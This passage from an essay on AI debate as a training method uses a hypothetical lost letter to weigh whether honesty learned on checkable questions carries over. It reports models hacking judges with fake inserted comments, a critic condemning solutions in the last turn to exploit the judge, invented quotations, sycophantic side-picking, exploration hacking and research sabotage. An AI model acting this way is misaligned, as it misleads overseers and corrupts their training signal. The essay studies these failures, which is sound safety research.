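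*Tool-MAD* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that comes closer. Its two debaters look up evidence as they argue, one in a fixed collection of documents and the other on the live web, and a judge rules only if they fail to agree. Searching the web can find a document neither side had considered, but it also finds many copies of the same report. In a sample of 200,000 news articles, Metales and colleagues matched 19% to a near-copy from another outlet. Their text-matching software missed every copy that an AI model had reworded, so an opponent may struggle to show that two reports share a source.

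If some records remain unopened, predictions about them could help with Hale's letter, even though nobody will ever be able to score a forecast about the letter itself. Suppose nobody has read the county court's files for 1874. Before anyone does, each debater states how likely it is that Orme sued Hale that summer, assuming the debater's own answer is right. Alice says 80% and Bob says 20%. Anyone who opens the files can then score these forecasts. If the files record a lawsuit, that counts 4 to 1 in Alice's favour, and if they don't, it counts 4 to 1 in Bob's.

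Bob's best response is to say 80% as well, arguing that Orme was quarrelsome and would have sued Hale over the failed sale anyway. The lawsuit then favors neither side. Making both debaters commit at the same time would not prevent this if Bob is a copy of Alice and can guess her figure. To stop him, the judge would need to know how likely a lawsuit was if the letter had not called off the sale, which is another claim about relevance. Still, this only keeps the lawsuit from counting against Bob, and if Orme was quarrelsome, there should be evidence of other quarrels, which Alice can look for.

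Defenders of a scientific theory usually have less freedom to choose their predictions, although they can still blame a failed prediction on a weak assumption.

In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) tried out advance predictions with AI agents representing three theories of how people sort things into categories. The agents proposed experiments on which the theories disagreed, and the system chose the most informative one. It recorded the predictions, generated a result from a computer model of one of the theories, and updated its confidence in each theory. The agents could then criticise their rivals and adjust their own models before the next round.

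When the simulated data had no noise, the system identified the right theory every time. With noisier data, it still always recovered one theory, but could no longer recover another once more than 10% of the responses were random. These results come only from simulations, and Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that the system was biased towards the theories it recovered best. Each theory was also written as a computer program, which fixed its predictions about each experiment. Hale's case lacks this advantage, because "The letter did not call off the sale" predicts very little until Bob adds assumptions of his own.

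### A verdict of "undetermined"

Scientists can also leave a question open, as Forber and Griffith did with what share of the extinctions the impact caused, but judges in debate experiments, such as those by Liu et al. and Rahman et al., usually have to choose one of two answers.

The ten-trace example shows how much a third option, "undetermined", could help. If each side may show only three traces and the judge answers "undetermined" to every tie, the judge decides 38% of disputes and is right in more than 99% of those. If the judge sees all ten traces and requires a lead of at least four, the judge decides 66% of disputes and is right in 98% of those. These figures assume genuine, independent traces of equal weight, so a real judge would do worse.

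Some protocols already let the judge leave a dispute unresolved. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an AI adjudicator considers each challenge with its reply and can rule for either one or call the point unresolved. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) has AI systems dispute each other's questions and answers before a panel of AI judges. If the panel is not unanimous, people decide, and if they find the dispute unresolved, the episode doesn't count. Trainers could drop undecided debates in the same way. This would keep guesses out of the training data, but the debaters would get no training signal on questions like Hale's.

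Judges that are allowed to answer "Unsure" may not do so when they should. Metales and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with this option. After one report of a false claim, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "Unsure" 89% of the time and accepted the claim 11% of the time, compared with 64% when it had to choose between true and false. But it accepted 59% of the claims after three identical reports, and all of them after three reports in different words. When the identical reports came with a note that they had a single source, it answered "Unsure" every time. The option therefore worked best when the judge also knew where the evidence came from.

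The trainer also has to decide how to score an "undetermined" verdict. Bob has three traces against seven, so he would lose a fair ruling. If "undetermined" counts as half a win for each debater, he gains by raising enough doubts about forgery and shared sources to make the judge give up. If it counts as a loss for both, Bob gains nothing by spreading doubt, but neither debater has a reason to admit that the evidence is thin, and the judge has to notice this unaided.

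Irving and colleagues' requirement that debaters justify any claim of ignorance would make Bob's tactic harder. He would have to name the traces he thought were forged or show which came from Orme, and Alice could reply to each point. If only the diary and the ledger survived, an honest debater could easily meet the requirement by showing that both depend on Orme and that a small change in one estimated rate would reverse the verdict.

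## Whether honesty trained on checkable questions carries over

Hale's letter is gone, but other sellers' letters survive. A trainer could collect a few thousand failed sales with surviving letters, hide the letters, have debaters argue from the diaries and ledgers, and compare each verdict with the letter. Once the debaters and the judge do well on those sales, the trainer would ask them about Hale. People who accept that debate needs checkable claims can fall back on this approach, which relies on training with checkable answers to carry over to questions nobody can check.

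For this to work, three things that held in training must also hold for Hale's sale:

- **The debaters' honesty.** Alice must still say 70% when she believes 70%, although nobody will ever open the letter.
- **The judge's skill.** A judge who learned to weigh ledgers and diaries must weigh Orme's equally well.
- **The link between winning and being right.** The arguments that win must still be mostly the true ones.

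Any of these can fail while the others hold. For instance, even if Alice and the judge behave as before, Bob may win with a trick that the surviving letters would have exposed.

### Honest answers and answers the checker would give

*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) posed this question and proposed a way to study it. A model that predicts both English and French text must understand a good deal of French. Suppose its trainers speak only English. With a textbook and a dictionary, they can check its answers about French grammar and word meanings, but not about a speaker's tone. They train it to answer accurately about grammar and meanings, then ask it about tone, and bilingual speakers grade those answers.

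Christiano guessed that this training would not be enough. He suggested also rewarding plausible answers about tone, because even a trainer who knows no French can tell when an answer doesn't address the question. A model could earn that reward either by telling the truth about tone or by bluffing convincingly. He hoped that telling the truth would be easier for a model that was already truthful about grammar and meanings, but he put the chance of a strong positive result at no better than about even.

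*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares an honest model, which gives the answer it considers most probable, with an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer its evaluator would consider most probable. Both give the same answer whenever the evaluator can read the letter, but they may give different answers about Hale's sale. Good results in training therefore can't show which kind of model the trainers have, as Christiano argued earlier in *Inaccessible Information*.

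Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce the simulator even if every evaluation in training was correct, as long as the method does not favor any of the models that score equally well. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model with the best possible score is a simulator.

The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the simulator. Training may happen to favour honesty, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn. But the theorem's definition of honesty is lenient. Alice only has to give the answer she thinks most probable, so she would count as honest even if she were 70% confident in it and claimed to be 99% confident.

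Some evidence suggests that honesty can carry over to questions outside the training set. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained a model to say, when asked, whether its previous answer was true, and its honesty extended beyond the training questions. They then repeated the training with hard questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, which it presumably believed. Training the model to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted its presumed belief, mostly stopped honesty from carrying over. Training it to call the answer true restored much of the effect.

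If a trainer uses circumstantial cases and a well-calibrated Alice says 70%, the surviving letters will contradict her in 30 of every hundred such sales. A trainer who treats those answers as lies teaches her to ignore her own beliefs. The quadratic scoring rule avoids this by scoring her answers against the outcomes in the letters, so she gets the best average score by honestly reporting 70%.

### What debaters learn by winning

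In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge. Its reward was the judge's confidence in its side, so the training used no correct answers. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had been trained on people's verdicts in earlier debates. Self-play raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training consultants to persuade the same judge did not raise it.

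The debaters' skill also carried over to another judge. Arnesen and colleagues showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the original judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants seem to have learned the quirks of one judge.

But the trained debaters had also learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story, which probably explains much of the improvement. Replying to the opponent seems to have mattered little, since judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who had not seen each other's cases. Debaters arguing about a burned letter would have no text to quote, so they could not improve in the same way.

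*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested debate training without a hidden text. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a weaker judge model that doesn't change during training votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. The baseline is ordinary training on AI feedback, in which the judge votes on Alice's solution without any criticism from Bob.

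| How the researchers trained Alice | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On the judge's votes, without Bob | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the judge's approval rose |
| On the judge's votes, with Bob | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| On the correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. Debate's stability is probably more useful than the extra two points, because a trainer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. In the baseline, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete.

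The paper also discusses a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which the proposer's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to exploit the judge. The critic harshly denounced every solution, so the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right, then condemned it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The reported results come from a single random seed, so the numbers are less reliable than the finding that the critic learned to exploit the judge.

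Alice's accuracy can rise while the judge's verdicts get worse, because she can learn as long as correct solutions earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are nearly useless for telling whether a solution is right, but a correct solution still earns two and a half times as much reward on average, so Alice keeps learning to solve the problems. If the judge can learn about a letter only from the debaters, and they can say anything, the equal-value proof shows that the two rates are the same, so further training gives Alice no reason to prefer the truth.

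### Persuasion may carry over better than accuracy

The DeepMind researchers also trained models on only a fifth of the problems. This badly hurt performance on new problems when they rewarded correct answers, but when they rewarded the judge's approval, the model's ability to win approval on new problems suffered much less. They conclude that convincing or hacking a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question. If so, training debaters on surviving letters may improve their ability to persuade the judge in Hale's case more than their accuracy about nineteenth-century sales.

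Bob's behaviour also suggests that telling a debater to be honest may not keep it honest during training. One set of instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, and other instructions that told him to attack led to the same behaviour. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solutions.

In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team accepts that Bob may lie. They compare him to a defence attorney and use only Alice's first answer after training. This makes sense if Bob's attacks improve Alice's answers. But the trained pair would not be two honest debaters who could be asked about Hale's letter. A trainer who followed this plan would ask Alice alone and trust that she had learned to answer correctly.

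In a more encouraging test, Alice was initially instructed to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instructions, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. The researchers suggest that solving the problems was an easier way to win than misleading the judge. That is plausible in mathematics, where the judge can follow a correct solution, but honesty may not be the easier way to win a dispute about a letter nobody has.

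The judge's skill may be the hardest of the three to carry over. Training on surviving letters could strengthen the habit of checking that helped the judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, but it would help only with the ledger, not with Bob's account of what Hale wrote.

Even general ability doesn't reliably carry over from easy questions to hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that some researchers found training on easy examples works almost as well as training on hard ones, while others found it brings little improvement.

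For tasks without an answer key, the DeepMind team suggests measuring progress with a stronger AI judge in place of the truth. This could expose some failures. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small judge quickly gave higher scores to the model it was training, while a much larger judge's scores for that model showed only limited improvement. But models trained with better judges did well on a benchmark partly by learning to manipulate the grading, for example by redefining the user's request to suit their answers.

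### Whether a sincere debater keeps its advantage

Trainers might not need to rely on honesty alone if sincere debaters are naturally more persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tested this with four models and 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. To find out what each model believed, the researchers asked it about every scenario five times and again in different words. They kept only the scenarios on which all four models were consistent.

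When a model could choose its side and was given a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it, it often chose the side it expected the judge to favour. Without the description, it rarely abandoned its own view. The actual judge, another AI model instructed to be objective, found all four models more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

This judge picked the same side of a given scenario in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing, so it evidently leaned toward that side already. If the debaters leaned the same way, as models with similar training might, they would win more often when arguing the side they believed, even if sincerity made no difference to their arguments. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the idea that lying is harder.

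When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments. They add that practice makes lying easier for people, though nobody knows whether it does for AI systems.

Debate training could provide that practice. If a trainer randomly assigns sides to two copies of a model, one copy in every debate has to argue against the belief they share, and training reinforces those of its arguments that succeed. Letting the copies choose their sides removes this requirement, but they still have an incentive to please the judge.

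### What the debate safety case assumes

Buhl and colleagues' safety case shows how a developer might rely on debate training in practice. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
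2. A system that plays this well gives correct answers, except in a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small during use, because the developer keeps training the system on debates about its new answers.
4. The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case on this basis yet. One obstacle to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Nobody knows how to rule it out reliably. Guan and Hou also report misaligned incentives in *When Debate Fails*, where they trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind. The problem arose even though Guan and Hou had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

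The second claim assumes that people's rulings on leaf claims reward correct answers reliably enough. When nobody has an answer key, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking whether the rulings look reasonable and show any known bias, but they acknowledge that this check would miss unknown biases. The assumption fails for the contents of Hale's letter, because a ruling can be no better than the surviving evidence.

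The safety case covers only technical research questions, on which it expects people to have less systematic bias. It also suggests letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people tend to misjudge. A developer who took this seriously would keep questions like Hale's out of debate training.

The third claim seems to avoid the question of whether honesty carries over, since training never stops. Continued training can correct a system whose behavior changes after release, but only when the judge has something to check. If the new questions include ones like Hale's, training will reward the answers that the judge already finds plausible.

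A low overall error rate could also hide these failures. Suppose 2% of a system's questions are uncheckable yes-or-no questions, and it answers all the others correctly. Its overall error rate is 1% if it guesses at random on the uncheckable questions and 2% if it lies on all of them. Buhl and colleagues anticipate this and assume that the remaining errors fall exactly where the judges cannot catch them and do as much harm as possible. They try to limit the damage by keeping the research system in an offline data centre and resetting it regularly. Those precautions might protect the company, but they wouldn't help anyone who needs to know what Hale wrote.

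### Telling the burned letter from the hidden one

The transfer argument is strongest when the debaters cannot tell whether an answer exists. If they have only a diary and a ledger, a sale whose letter is in the trainer's safe can look exactly like one whose letter is gone. But Orme wrote in her diary that she burned the letter. The trainer could delete that line, or add similar lines to diaries from sales whose letters survive, but a capable model might find other clues.

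A trainer could test for this by using only sales whose letters survive, telling half the debaters that someone will open the letter after the debate and the rest that the buyer burned it. With about 290 debates in each group, the trainer would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of honest reports from 80% in the first group to 70% in the second. Neither Arnesen and colleagues nor the DeepMind team made this comparison. The closest evidence is that models in the experiment on sincerity changed sides after reading a description of the judge, which shows that they adapt to what they know about whoever decides. The test would miss a debater that suspected the trainer still had the letter.

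Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity. Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only training that depends on a model's behaviour. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used probes, simple detectors that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. But they failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, which is very close to what an evaluation simulator does.

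Probes trained on every kind of example, including sycophantic ones, worked well throughout. But to build such a probe, trainers need examples they already know to be lies. They would then have to trust the probe on questions where they have no examples, which again assumes that what it learned transfers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) considers two further difficulties. A method may pick up some feature more prominent than truth, and the data may include tasks that the model cannot solve at all.

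Hale's letter may well be a task of that last kind. If the debaters have only the diary and the ledger, a perfect probe would reveal that Alice puts the chance that the letter called off the sale at 57%. That would expose Bob's 99% as a bluff, but it would not make Alice's estimate more certain.
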